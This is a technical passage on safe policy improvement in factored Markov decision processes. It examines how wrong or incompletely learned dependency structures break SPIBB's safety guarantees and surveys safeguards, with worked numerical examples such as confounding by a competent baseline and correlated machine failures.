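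With small logs, both structure-learning algorithms missed many parents in SysAdmin and Stock-Trading. For k-meteorologists, the number of missed parents fell suddenly at a certain log size, because all its learners reached the required number of mismatches at about the same log size. In Taxi, few parents were missed even with small logs, since there are only four variables.

For SL, the number of missing parents did not fall steadily in SysAdmin and Stock-Trading. Simão and Spaan trace this to a change they made because some settings never occur in Taxi. When comparing the estimates for two combinations of candidates, they use only settings that occur at least once in the log. In a small log, few settings do, so good candidates can pass. As the log grows, more settings appear, often with only one or two samples. If a machine's only sample for a setting is a failure, the estimated failure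 probability is 1. If the other estimate is 0.05, the L1 distance between the two distributions is 1.9, so even the correct candidate fails. SL then returns "I do not know" until it has enough data for all the settings.

This comparison is stricter than necessary. To predict what happens in state s, SL only has to compare the settings that match s, which is how Simão defines the test in his thesis. A setting with a single sample would then affect only the states that match it.

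### Learning without a limit on the number of parents

Other structure learners don't require an in-degree bound, and Simão suggests that even methods without guarantees could make the algorithm more practical. Many of these learners use a score that rewards fit to the data and penalizes complexity. *Active Learning of Dynamic Bayesian Networks* reports that two common scores, BIC and BDe, sometimes miss most of the dependencies needed for an accurate model, typically when the effect of an action depends on many variables. Changing the weight of BIC's complexity penalty can improve the result.

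Chakraborty and Stone (2011), in *Structure Learning in Ergodic Factored MDPs*, give an online algorithm, LSE-RMax, that has a guarantee without knowing the in-degree. It looks for the smallest set of parents that no larger set improves on. In the simplest version, the user knows the order in which variables are likely to matter, such as the distance between machines, but not how many of them do. The algorithm adds one variable at a time and checks whether any estimated probability changes by more than

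√(log(2/ρ)/(2N)) + √(log(2/ρ)/(2N′))

where N and N′ are the numbers of samples behind the two estimates and ρ is the permitted chance of a false alarm. With 200 and 100 samples and ρ = 0.05, this margin is 0.23. If no later addition exceeds the margin, the algorithm stops at the current set. When the order is unknown, it has to test all possible sets.

In Stock-Trading, LSE-RMax identified the correct parents for almost 85 percent of the variables within 1,000 steps. In an eight-machine ring, it found all the correct parents in about 400 steps, but the order was known and every machine had the same structure. Chakraborty and Stone set ρ to 0.99 in these experiments, which reduces the margin in the example to 0.10 but provides practically no confidence.

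The guarantee also requires that every state be reachable from every other state under any policy, and that the planning horizon be long enough that any plan based on a model with missing parents clearly falls short of the optimum. Chakraborty and Stone argue that guessing a long horizon requires less data than guessing a large in-degree, because the data requirement grows polynomially with the horizon but exponentially with the in-degree.

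The algorithm also relies on exploration, so it is risky to use on a fixed log. When a larger set has too few samples for a comparison, the algorithm accepts the smaller set by default. Online, further exploration can correct this. But in the earlier example with two pumps and a fuse, the log never contains a state with both pumps running, so adding the pumps never improves the prediction for the fuse. The algorithm would leave them out and predict that the fuse holds even when both pumps run. With d = 3, SL and k-meteorologists would return "I do not know", because they have no samples of that setting.

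## What happens to the guarantee when the assumed structure is wrong?

The tolerated failure probability δ only accounts for unrepresentative logs. If the assumed structure is wrong, the guarantee can fail on almost every log, and more data then tightens the algorithm's error bounds without making its estimates more accurate. Including an unnecessary parent only means that the algorithm needs more data, but leaving out a real one can lead it to replace a good baseline with a much worse policy.

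All the theorems so far assume that the structure is correct. Factored Πb-SPIBB needs the true dependency function, the structure-learning version needs a true upper limit on the number of parents, and parametric SPIBB needs probabilities to be equal wherever the modeller wrote the same formula. Neither of the two 2019 papers by Simão and Spaan analyses a false structure. The results below come from checking where their proof fails without a correct structure.

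The proof relies on the assumed structure in two places. Weissman's inequality requires all samples in a component to come from one distribution, and Strehl's lemma applies to the joint next state only if the variables' next values are independent.

### Extra parents cost data, missing parents cause bias

If the modeller adds an irrelevant on-off variable to the parents of every machine in the eight-machine ring, each component splits into two with the same true distribution. The proof still works, because all the samples in each new component come from one distribution. But each gets only half the samples, and the larger number of components raises the threshold by about 6 percent, so reaching it takes about 2.1 times as much data. With an irrelevant parent that has ten values, reaching it would take about 12 times as much.

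Leaving out a true parent is different because the component then mixes samples from several distributions. *Off-policy Model-based Learning under Unknown Factored Dynamics* (Hallak, Schnitzler and colleagues, 2015) writes the estimate for any assumed set of parents as how often an outcome and a parent setting occur together under the baseline, divided by how often that parent setting occurs. The baseline's influence cancels if the set contains all the true parents, but generally remains if any are missing.

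*An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) studies the same effect in algorithms that merge similar states. The estimate approaches an average of the merged states' distributions, weighted by each state's share of the samples. With a missing parent, the weights depend on how often the baseline took the action at each value of that parent. The average therefore reflects the baseline as well as the environment, and it can be badly wrong for a policy that takes the action in other circumstances.

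Starre and colleagues also show that the merged samples need not be independent. The outcome of one transition can affect which of the merged states the system returns to, which changes the distribution of the next sample. Weissman's inequality assumes independent samples, so they use martingale inequalities instead, which allow each sample's distribution to depend on the past. These inequalities show that the estimate is close to the weighted average, but they don't show that the average is close to the true transition probabilities.

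### A good baseline can make a bad action look good

Suppose each episode has one decision, and success earns 1. Action a succeeds with probability 0.9 when X = 0 and 0.1 when X = 1. Action b succeeds with probability 0.5 regardless of X. X is 0 in half of all episodes. The baseline always takes a when X = 0 and mostly takes b when X = 1, which is nearly the best possible policy. But the modeller leaves X out of the parents of success.

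| | X = 0 | X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in the log | 950 | 950 |
| Times the baseline took a | 950 | 50 |
| True success probability of a | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Pooled estimate for a | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| L1 error according to Weissman's inequality (δ = 0.05) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| True L1 error | 0.08 | 1.52 |

The pooled estimate is (950 · 0.9 + 50 · 0.1)/1,000 = 0.86. It's accurate at X = 0, where almost all the samples come from, but far too high at X = 1. With 1,000 pooled samples of a and 900 of b, every pair counts as known under a threshold of 100. Since 0.86 is more than the 0.5 for b, the algorithm takes a in every episode, and the success rate falls from about 0.69 to 0.50.

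The estimated model instead predicts a rise from 0.69 to 0.86. Subtracting the supposed sampling error for both policies still leaves an apparent guaranteed gain of about 0.07. The model also predicts the baseline's success rate correctly. For 1,000 uses of a and 900 uses of b, both the model and the true probabilities give 1,310 expected successes. The model's errors for a at X = 0 and X = 1 cancel out as long as the policy uses a the way the baseline did.

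A flat method with the same threshold would have counted only 50 samples of a at X = 1, kept the baseline's probability for that pair, and returned the baseline unchanged. SPIBB's protection depends on counting the right samples, and here pooling in the 950 samples from X = 0 hides the shortage at X = 1. The flat method is safe only because the log records X. If it didn't, the flat method would pool the same samples.

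More data of the same kind makes the problem worse. With a hundred times as many episodes, the supposed L1 error shrinks from 0.09 to 0.009 around the same wrong number, while the true error at X = 1 stays at 1.52. The flat method would have 5,000 samples of a at X = 1, so it would learn that a rarely works there, stop using it, and raise the success rate to 0.70.

The failure occurs because the baseline takes action a only in cases where it works, which makes a look good in general. Statisticians call this effect confounding. A baseline that ignored X would have produced an estimate of 0.5, the correct success rate for taking a in every episode. The same environment can therefore produce very different estimated transition probabilities depending on which baseline collected the data.

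Setting the in-degree limit too low can have the same effect in the structure-learning version. If no candidate contains all the true parents, k-meteorologists keeps the candidate that predicts best on the log, where X = 1 in only 5 percent of the samples of a. Leaving out X raises the average squared error for a by 0.03. If there is room for only one more parent, any variable that reduces the error by more than 0.03 takes the place of X.

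### Machines that fail together

Complete parent sets are not enough if the next values are correlated, as with the earlier two machines on one power supply:

| Next state | True probability | Product formula |
|---|---|---|
| Both run | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Only machine 1 runs | 0 | 0.09 |
| Only machine 2 runs | 0 | 0.09 |
| Both fail | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The L1 error is 0.36. With eight machines on the same supply, it rises to 1.14, because the formula gives only a 43 percent chance that all eight keep running.

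The effect of a wrong structure depends on the rewards. If each running machine earns the same amount, the expected reward at the next step depends only on each machine's own failure probability, which is correct in the model.

Suppose the plant needs at least one of two machines. The baseline usually runs them on separate supplies, where each fails independently with probability 0.15, so both fail 2.25 percent of the time. It also uses a shared supply often enough for those state-action pairs to be known. There, each machine fails 10 percent of the time, and they always fail together. The product formula treats the failures as independent and predicts that both machines fail only 1 percent of the time, so the algorithm switches to the shared supply. Outages rise from 2.25 to 10 percent. A flat method would count the joint failures directly and find the 10 percent rate.

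Robust planning alone doesn't solve this. The guarantee that Schnitzer and colleagues prove requires the true environment to be among the models the planner considers, which include only a narrow range of correlated distributions. If the interval estimated from the log for each machine's failure probability is 0.09 to 0.11, even interval arithmetic allows a joint failure probability of at most 0.0121. More data would narrow the range further. The same problem arises with the missing parent, because an exact 95 percent interval for the success probability of a runs from about 0.84 to 0.88.

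### Probabilities that only look equal

Wrongly tied parameters act like a missing parent, because the experiments that Engelen and colleagues merge are then no longer identical.

Suppose moves in the 25-cell grid succeed with probability 0.75, except in one icy cell, where they succeed with probability 0.3. The assumed structure omits a parent, the label that records whether a cell is icy, so it pools samples from all cells into one estimate. The baseline avoids the ice, so only 2 percent of the samples come from the icy cell, and the shared estimate is 0.741. The L1 error is 0.018 in the other cells and 0.88 in the icy one. If the shortest route crosses the icy cell, the new policy may well take it.

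The same can happen in a factored model whose dependency function merges components that behave differently. Treating all eight machines in a ring as identical is wrong if one old machine fails more often than the rest. Merging all the actions that don't restart a given machine is also wrong if restarting one machine causes a power surge in the next.

A parametric model can also be wrong about which transitions are possible, which can cause errors in game-based pruning. In the earlier maintenance example, the algorithm deletes the patch because, according to the model, leaving the machine alone guarantees a return of 10.

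Suppose an unattended machine breaks at half of all steps, but the modeller has overlooked that it can break. Leaving the machine alone is then worth only about 1.8, while a patch that almost always leaves it slow is worth nearly 4.5. The algorithm still deletes the patch, however many breakdowns the log contains.

### Adding the structural error to the bound

The safety proof can be repaired by adding the structural error to the sampling error. For a known pair (s, a), let Pᵢ(x | s, a) be the true probability that variable Xᵢ takes the value x next, and let P̄ᵢ(x) be the weighted average that the pooled estimate approaches. The bias from pooling is the L1 distance between the two:

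bᵢ(s, a) = Σₓ |P̄ᵢ(x) − Pᵢ(x | s, a)|

If a component mixes two cases whose distributions are an L1 distance D apart, the bias for a case that supplies a share w of the logged samples is (1 − w)D, so the rarer case has the larger bias. In the example with action a, D is 1.6, and the bias is 0.05 · 1.6 = 0.08 at X = 0 and 0.95 · 1.6 = 1.52 at X = 1.

The error from ignoring correlations is the L1 distance between the true joint distribution and the product of the true single-variable distributions:

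c(s, a) = Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P₁(s′₁ | s, a) · … · Pₙ(s′ₙ | s, a)|

where the sum runs over all next states s′. This is the 0.36 of the two machines. The repaired proof then has three steps:

1. With mᵢ samples, each component estimate is within ε/|X| of its weighted average, and therefore within ε/|X| + bᵢ of the truth. A martingale version of Weissman's inequality has the same form as the original, so the thresholds stay the same.
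2. By Strehl's lemma, the product of the estimates is within ε + Σᵢ bᵢ of the product of the true single-variable distributions.
3. That product is within c of the true joint distribution.

The L1 error of a known pair is therefore at most ε + Σᵢ bᵢ + c. Let B be the largest value of Σᵢ bᵢ + c. Replacing ε by ε + B in the safety theorem gives

ζ = 4(ε + B)Vmax/(1 − γ) − [V(π, M̂) − V(π_b, M̂)]

More data reduces ε, but B has no reason to shrink. With a correct structure B is zero, and this is the original theorem.

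The formula still has the gap described earlier for known actions that lead to unfamiliar states. A wrong structure widens it because the estimates for bootstrapped pairs are biased too.

A version that avoids the borrowed step bounds the error in one policy's estimated value by

γVmax(ε + uB + 2w)/(1 − γ)

Here w is the share of discounted time spent in bootstrapped pairs, as before, and u is the share spent in known pairs with structural bias. A large bias in a rare situation therefore has a limited effect, provided the new policy doesn't make that situation more common.

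### How small the bias has to be

Even with unlimited data, so that ε is zero, the bound tolerates very little bias. The table ignores the predicted improvement:

| Discount factor γ | Largest B that limits the loss to 10 percent of Vmax | B at which the bound becomes useless |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.00125 | 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 0.00025 | 0.005 |

The shared power supply has a B of 0.36, which is too large in every row. With γ = 0.95 and eight machines, a 10 percent limit allows each machine an L1 bias of about 0.00016, so its failure probability may be off by only 0.00008. No engineer could promise that from general knowledge of the machines. The repaired bound is mainly useful when the horizon is short, when physics or design keeps the influence close to zero, or when the predicted improvement is larger than the error term. The last case needs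 care, because in the example with action a, the bias created the predicted improvement.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every error pushes the value in the worst direction. A formula in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* shows more precisely which errors matter. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) writes the change in performance as a sum over states and actions:

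V(π, M) − V(π_b, M) = Σ d(s) · [π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)] · Q_b(s, a)

where d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s under the new policy, and Q_b(s, a) is the true return from taking a once and then following the baseline. States where the two policies agree contribute nothing. In the example, the policies differ only at X = 1, where 95 percent of the probability moves from b to a. The true change is 0.5 · 0.95 · (0.1 − 0.5) = −0.19. The estimated model uses 0.86 instead of 0.1 and gets +0.17.

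Structural bias is therefore harmless if it doesn't change the ranking of the actions. If a succeeded with probability 0.7 at X = 1 instead of 0.1, the pooled estimate of 0.89 would still be wrong, but switching from b to a would improve the policy.

A small bias can also be worth accepting when data are scarce. Suppose a component has 100 samples for each setting of its parents, and one parent has ten values but only a weak influence. For a binary variable, Weissman's inequality gives an L1 error of about 0.27. Dropping the weak parent leaves about 1,000 samples per setting and an error of about 0.09, which lowers the total error bound if the bias is below 0.18. With 10,000 samples per setting, dropping it would lower the bound only if the bias were below about 0.02.

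### Research on approximately factored environments

Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization*, treat this trade-off as a design choice. They group the state variables into components, drop weak dependencies, and include the resulting error in their theorem. Like the repaired bound, their analysis separates the error from correlated transitions from the error from missing dependencies. For rewards between 0 and 1, the estimated optimal values are then within

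ε + γΔ_P/(1 − γ)² + Δ_R/(1 − γ)

of the true ones with high probability, where Δ_P and Δ_R are the structural errors in the transitions and rewards. Since Vmax is 1/(1 − γ) for such rewards, the transition term has the same form as the bias term in the repaired SPIBB bound, apart from the factor of 4.

However, they define Δ_P as the largest error in the probability of any single next state, and the theorem can't be correct with that definition. For example, ten switches might change at random at every step, but always so that an even number of them is on. Each switch is on half the time, so the product formula gives all 1,024 combinations the same probability. Half of these are impossible, and the other half are really twice as likely. No single probability is off by more than 1/1,024, so with γ = 0.95 the theorem limits the bias to 0.37.

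If the reward is 1 whenever an even number of switches is on, a state with an even number on is worth 20, but the factored model values it at 10.5, an error of 9.5. The L1 error, which sums the absolute deviations over all next states, is 1 here. The bound holds with this definition of error, but it requires a much better factorization.

The experiments still show the trade-off. In one, the state had four variables with five values each, and the true transitions didn't factor exactly. Lu and colleagues compared full factorization, two components, and no factorization over 200 trials. Full factorization was most accurate with few samples, two components with a moderate number, and no factorization with many. As the theory predicts, the error of both factored versions eventually stopped falling, each at a different level.

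Another experiment used a battery at a wind farm, where the controller decides when to charge. The state consists of wind power, electricity price and stored energy. Wind power has some influence on the next price, but the factored model ignores this influence. With 60,000 samples, roughly a year of data, the factored method still had 19.3 percent lower penalty costs than the unfactored one. This suggests that it can be worth ignoring an influence the modeller knows to be weak.

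These results don't carry over directly to safe policy improvement. Lu and colleagues assume a generative model, a simulator that can produce a sample for any state and action. Their method sets the ignored variables to a fixed default value when it collects samples, so the estimates don't depend on a baseline's behavior. A learner working from a log can't set these variables. The theorem also compares the estimated values with the optimal ones and gives no guarantee relative to a baseline.

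Hallak and colleagues work with logged data, but they only estimate the value of a given policy. Their algorithm, G-SCOPE, adds parents one at a time and stops when the remaining ones have too little measurable effect. Its error bound includes terms for the weak parents it overlooks, and those terms don't shrink with more data.

In Taxi, G-SCOPE was more accurate than a method given the true parents when there were very few trajectories, because it used a simpler model. It also had much lower error than two model-free methods on the video game Space Invaders, where the state is 1,024 bits of memory and nobody knows whether the factored assumption holds. That test had only five trials, and the model-free methods did no better than always predicting a value of zero.

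Guaranteeing safe improvement when the structure is wrong and the log is limited remains an open problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats that more data never removes the error from approximate factorization. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that existing theory handles either a wrong model with good coverage or a correct model with poor coverage. The two problems interact because a wrong model changes which states seem worth reaching, and therefore which states the log needs to cover. In the repaired bound, this interaction is implicit in B, which depends on where the baseline collected its samples.

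### Leaving out interactions between actions

In *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023) take a related approach and factor the actions, which are combinations of drugs. They estimate the value of a combination as a sum with one term per drug, where each term may depend on the patient's whole state. With three drugs that are each either given or not, this takes six estimates per state instead of eight, and the saving grows quickly with more drugs.

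The sum is exact if the treatments act on separate parts of the problem, the rewards add up, and the policy chooses each treatment separately. Tang and colleagues show that none of these conditions is necessary. If the treatments interact, the sum omits the interaction, whose effect distorts the other estimates.

Suppose two drugs are each worth 1 alone but only 0.5 together, and giving neither is worth 0. If the log covers all four options equally, the best-fitting additive model predicts 0.625 for one drug and 0.875 for both, so the algorithm recommends both. If the baseline policy comes from doctors who know about the interaction and never combine the drugs, the log has no evidence of the interaction, and the model predicts a value of 2 for the combination.

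When the interaction strengthens the drugs' separate benefits, the estimates are still biased but the recommendation is correct. Tang and colleagues therefore consider their method suitable for treatments that work through different mechanisms, and unsuitable for drugs that counteract each other.

One test of the factored method used a simulator of sepsis patients. Antibiotics and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) both affect blood pressure in the simulator, so the assumption that each drug affects a separate part of the patient's state is partly false. When the data came from random treatment, the factored method did better with fewer than about 5,000 episodes, and the unfactored method did better with more. When the data never included the best treatment combination, the factored method did better even with a lot of data, because the unfactored method cannot infer the value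 of a combination it has never seen.

On real hospital records from 19,287 patients, the factored policy's estimated score was 91.6 (standard error 2.1), compared with 90.3 for the clinicians, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The method has no safety guarantee relative to the clinicians, and Tang and colleagues call for further investigation with clinicians before anyone uses such algorithms in practice.

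## How can a wrong structure be detected or made less harmful?

A user who doubts the assumed structure can add possible parent variables, test whether the pooled samples agree, plan with several structures at once, or evaluate the finished policy on data the algorithm hasn't used. But no test on logged data can confirm a pooled estimate for an action that the baseline never took in the given situation. Factoring offers the most over a flat method in these cases, and a safeguard can do little there except keep the baseline.

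### Adding doubtful parents

The simplest safeguard is to include every variable that might be a parent. The theorem for Factored Πb-SPIBB already covers unnecessary parents, so this needs no new algorithm.

Take the SysAdmin ring of eight machines again, with nine actions, δ = 0.05 and an evenly spread log. The thresholds and transitions are in units of 1/ε²:

| Assumed structure | Components | Threshold | Transitions needed |
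|---|---|---|---|
| Correct parents only | 576 | 1,374 | 99,000 |
| One extra binary parent for one machine | 648 | 1,390 | 200,000 |
| One extra binary parent for every machine | 1,152 | 1,463 | 211,000 |
| Two extra binary parents for one machine | 792 | 1,415 | 408,000 |

Adding one doubtful parent to a single machine doubles the data needed, because a state-action pair is known only if all its components are known. Giving every other machine an extra parent as well then requires only about 5 percent more data.

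In a real log, the extra data needed is spread less evenly. If the added variable is on 5 percent of the time, pairs where it is on need about 20 times as much data, while the others need only about 6 percent more. The shortage of data for the rare pairs triggers the safeguard. In the earlier example where the modeller leaves out X, adding it splits the 1,000 samples of action a into 950 at X = 0 and 50 at X = 1. With a threshold of 100, 50 samples are too few, so taking a at X = 1 goes back into the bootstrapped set and the algorithm keeps the baseline's probability there.

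Extra parents don't help with variables that nobody recorded, or with machines that fail together. Merging such machines into one variable solves the second problem, but the modeller has to know which ones to merge. Merging two neighbours in the ring takes about 1.7 times as much data as the original structure.

### Comparing pooled and separate estimates

A modeller who isn't sure whether X matters can split the samples of action a by the value of X and compare the two success rates. Weissman's inequality gives each rate a margin of error, and a difference larger than the two margins combined is evidence of a missing parent. With 950 uses of a at X = 0 and 95 percent confidence for each margin, the test can detect these differences:

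| Uses of a at X = 1 | Smallest L1 difference that raises an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | no test possible |
| 2 | none (it would have to exceed 2) |
| 10 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.21 |
| 5,000 | 0.13 |

In the original example, the true difference is 1.6, so 50 samples are enough to detect it. But suppose a succeeds with probability 0.7 at X = 1, and b always succeeds with probability 0.8. The difference for a is now 0.4, which the test will usually miss with 50 samples. The pooled estimate for a is 0.89, so the algorithm switches from b to a and does worse.

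The test is weakest where pooling changes the policy most. Pooling turns a bootstrapped state-action pair into a known one only when the pair's own count is below the flat threshold, since a flat method would already treat a pair with more samples as known. With a threshold of 10, such a pair has at most nine samples, and a binary variable's success probability would have to differ by about 45 percentage points for the test to flag it. With a deterministic baseline, the pair may have no samples.

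Testing many variables makes this harder. In the eight-machine ring, each of the 576 components has five non-parent machines, and splitting the samples by each of them gives 5,760 groups. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, the margin for a group of 50 samples has to rise from 0.38 to 0.70. It may be better to accept some false alarms, since a false alarm only adds an unnecessary parent, while a missed parent can lead to a worse policy.

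Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the pooled estimate is accurate either. The data are still consistent with a difference between the two groups at least as large as the smaller group's margin of error. So without a structural assumption, the log provides no more information about a state-action pair than the pair's own samples do.

A similar test can find correlated outcomes by comparing how often two machines fail together with the product of their failure rates. For the two machines on one power supply, 100 samples should contain about ten joint failures, while the product formula predicts one. But tests on pairs of variables can miss larger patterns. For the ten switches where the number turned on is always even, any test on nine or fewer switches would find no dependence.

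The SL learner in Simão and Spaan's structure-learning algorithm already makes comparisons of this kind, so the idea has been published in combination with SPIBB, but using it to check an expert's structure is still a proposal.

### Adding parents only when they change the estimate

G-SCOPE, the policy-evaluation algorithm by Hallak and colleagues, uses such comparisons to build the parent sets from nothing. For each variable, it works as follows:

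1. Start with no parents.
2. Add each remaining variable provisionally and measure how far the estimated distribution moves in L1 distance. Consider only parent settings and actions with more than N samples, and record the largest movement.
3. If the largest movement for any variable exceeds C₂ + 2ε, make that variable a parent and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The sample requirement is N = (2k²/ε²) · log(2k/δ₁), where k is the number of values a variable can take and δ₁ is the permitted failure probability for one estimate. C₂ allows for variables that aren't parents but still carry some information about the outcome. The search doesn't try every combination of parents, so its running time grows only with the square of the number of variables. G-SCOPE then simulates the new policy in the resulting model.

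The sample requirement prevents noise from adding parents, but it can also exclude a parent that matters only in rare situations. For ε = 0.1, δ₁ = 0.05 and binary variables, N is about 3,500. In the example with action a, even the most favourable choice of ε would require about 61 uses of a at X = 1, and the log has 50. At X = 0, adding X moves the estimate only from 0.86 to 0.90, which is too small a change for G-SCOPE to add X as a parent. G-SCOPE would therefore leave out X, as the modeller did, but would include it with a hundred times as much data.

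Hallak and colleagues prove an error bound under three assumptions:

- As long as a parent with a strong influence is missing, some such parent moves the estimate more than any non-parent does, by a margin of C₁.
- Once all the strong parents are included, a non-parent moves the estimate by at most C₂.
- Including one weak parent doesn't make another much more informative, up to an allowance C₃.

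If C₁ is large enough compared with ε and C₂, the error in the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, at most

T²(δ* + Dε*), where ε* = (4m + 1)ε + mC₂ + m²C₃

T is the number of steps, D the number of variables and m the largest number of true parents. The term δ* covers situations with too few samples. It grows with the mismatch between the policies. This mismatch compares how often each policy produces a given parent setting and action. In the example, a policy that always takes action a takes it at X = 1 in 50 percent of episodes, compared with 2.5 percent for the baseline, so the mismatch is 20. If the baseline never took a at X = 1, the mismatch would be infinite and the bound would be useless.

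The bound has no factor for the number of joint states, but its constants are as impractical as those of the SPIBB theorems. One of the test problems has 20 binary variables, with up to four parents each, and 200 steps. Even if C₂ and C₃ are zero, the bound for this problem is smaller than the largest possible return only when ε is below about 0.000015, which requires more than 160 billion samples per parent setting.

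The assumptions can also fail in simple systems. Suppose an alarm sounds when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time, independently of the other. Knowing the state of one switch leaves the chance of an alarm at 50 percent, so G-SCOPE adds neither switch. Hallak and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such problems require algorithms that search combinations of variables.

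In the Taxi experiment, which used 40 trials and logs of up to 2,000 trajectories, G-SCOPE was at first more accurate than a method given the true parents, but the two became about equally accurate as the logs grew. On randomly generated problems with 20 variables and logs of only 20 or 200 trajectories, G-SCOPE was slightly less accurate than the method with known parents but much more accurate than the model-free methods. These problems had over a million joint states, too many for a flat model.

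However, the baseline in every experiment chose its actions uniformly at random, which can't create the confounding in the example with X. The experiments therefore show that greedy selection can work well with varied data, but not that it is safe with logs from a competent controller. G-SCOPE evaluates a policy rather than improving one, so combining it with SPIBB would also need a separate safety proof.

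### Keeping several structures

When run with k-meteorologists, Simão and Spaan's structure-learning algorithm for SPIBB already keeps several candidate structures and copies the baseline wherever they disagree. This safeguard needs enough samples for every remaining candidate, and it fails if they all leave out the same parent.

Another option is to give each structure a probability. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (Ross and Pineau, 2008) does this for an agent that learns while it acts. The agent samples eight or ten graphs and keeps counts for each. After every transition, it multiplies each graph's weight by the probability of the observed outcome under that graph. When all the graphs predict poorly, the agent draws new ones that fit the full history better.

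In the example with X, suppose a smaller log contains 38 uses of a at X = 0, of which 34 succeeded. Before seeing the data, we consider X equally likely to be a parent or not, and every value of each unknown success probability equally likely.

| Uses of a at X = 1, all failures | Probability that X is a parent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 95% |

Two failures are strong evidence here, although the comparison test could never flag a problem with two samples. With no samples at X = 1, each graph's probability stays at 50 percent. The graph without X predicts a success rate of about 0.88 there, while the graph with X has no data and predicts 0.5. SPIBB could therefore put a state-action pair in the bootstrapped set unless graphs with at least 95 percent of the total probability make nearly the same prediction for it.

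This protection depends on the initial probabilities. A common choice favours simple graphs by multiplying the probability by a fixed factor for each extra parent. If that factor is 0.05, the graph with X starts just below 5 percent, and the rule excludes it even though the log contains no evidence against it.

Sampling only a few graphs is also risky. A structure with a 5 percent probability has about a 60 percent chance of being missed in ten samples, and it takes 59 samples to reduce that chance to 5 percent. Ten may be enough for an agent that aims for a good average return, but a safety check has to consider unlikely structures that would do great harm.

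Ross and Pineau tested their method on networks of 10, 12 and 13 computers, with 50 simulations of 1,500 steps each. In the 10-computer network, it reached the optimal return within 200 steps, about as fast as when it was given the structure. In the densely connected 12-computer network, it learned the transition probabilities faster than when it was given the correct graph, because it started with simpler graphs that needed fewer samples. The agent started with the information that connections work in both directions and that a reboot always succeeds without affecting other computers.

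Their agent could explore, and their method has no guarantee relative to a baseline, so using it with SPIBB is a proposal. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs*, by Katt, Oliehoek and Amato, extends the approach to environments where the agent can't observe the full state.

Recent causal methods also learn structure from recorded data. *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (2026) describes FOCUS, which learns from offline data which variables influence each other and restricts its world model to those influences. *CausalGDP* (2026) turns a learned graph into weights between 0 and 1, so the model can include an influence partially.

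But these weights represent how strong an influence is, not how certain it is. A weight near zero could mean that a variable has no effect, or that the baseline never created the conditions in which the effect would show. SPIBB needs to distinguish these cases because it should copy the baseline only in the second case.

### Testing the finished policy on held-out data

The last safeguard ignores the model and estimates the new policy's return directly from recorded trajectories. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, use importance sampling, which multiplies each trajectory's return by

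π(a₁ | s₁)/π_b(a₁ | s₁) · π(a₂ | s₂)/π_b(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(a_T | s_T)/π_b(a_T | s_T)

Trajectories that are more likely under the new policy than under the baseline get more weight. If the baseline has some chance of taking each action that the new policy might take, the average weighted return is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return. The method then computes a lower confidence bound on that return, and the user deploys the policy only if the bound is high enough.

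In the example with X, evaluating the policy that always takes a gives episodes with X = 0 a weight of 1. Episodes with X = 1 get a weight of 20 if the baseline took a and 0 if it took b. The expected estimate is 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.5, which is correct. With 1,520 held-out episodes, the standard error is about 0.03, so a test that requires the policy to beat the baseline's 0.69 would easily reject it, even if nobody knows that X is a parent.

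The test must use data that was not used to choose the policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses a fifth of the trajectories to find one candidate policy and the rest to test it. If the candidate fails, the algorithm reports that it found no solution. Testing two candidates on the same data could double the chance of approving a bad one. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) clarifies that k repeated tests raise the bound on that chance from δ to kδ.

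Holding back so much data can leave too little to improve on the baseline. In Taxi, a log of 50 trajectories would leave 10 for computing the policy, while Factored Πb-SPIBB needed 20 to improve on the baseline.

The larger problem is that the weights multiply over time. In the earlier SPIBB example with four actions, the new policy raises the probability of a₃ from 0.3 to 0.7, a ratio of 2.33. If this happened at each of 20 steps, a single trajectory could have a weight of 23 million, and the variance of the weights would be about 530,000. SPIBB limits this growth because the ratio is exactly 1 for bootstrapped pairs. If the policies differed at only three steps, the variance would be about 6.

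Thomas and colleagues show how severe the problem is using 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps from a simulated car that has to climb a hill. They scaled returns to between 0 and 1, and the average weighted return was 0.191. A standard inequality gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million, because a weighted return could in theory reach 10^9.4. Their own method caps weighted returns, which can only lower the average, so the lower bound stays valid. This raised the bound to 0.154.

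In a simulator built from a company's advertising data, the new policy's expected return was 0.086, compared with 0.0765 for the baseline. Even the improved method needed two million trajectories to show with 95 percent confidence that the new policy was better.

Thomas and colleagues also use two approximate tests that need less data: Student's t-test and the statistical bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate uncertainty. Both can exceed the permitted error rate. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) needs less data because it resamples learned transition models, but it again relies on the assumed structure. If every resampled model leaves out X, they will all predict a success rate of about 0.86 for a. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) improves importance sampling by splitting the actions into parts, but requires the user to supply a suitable split.

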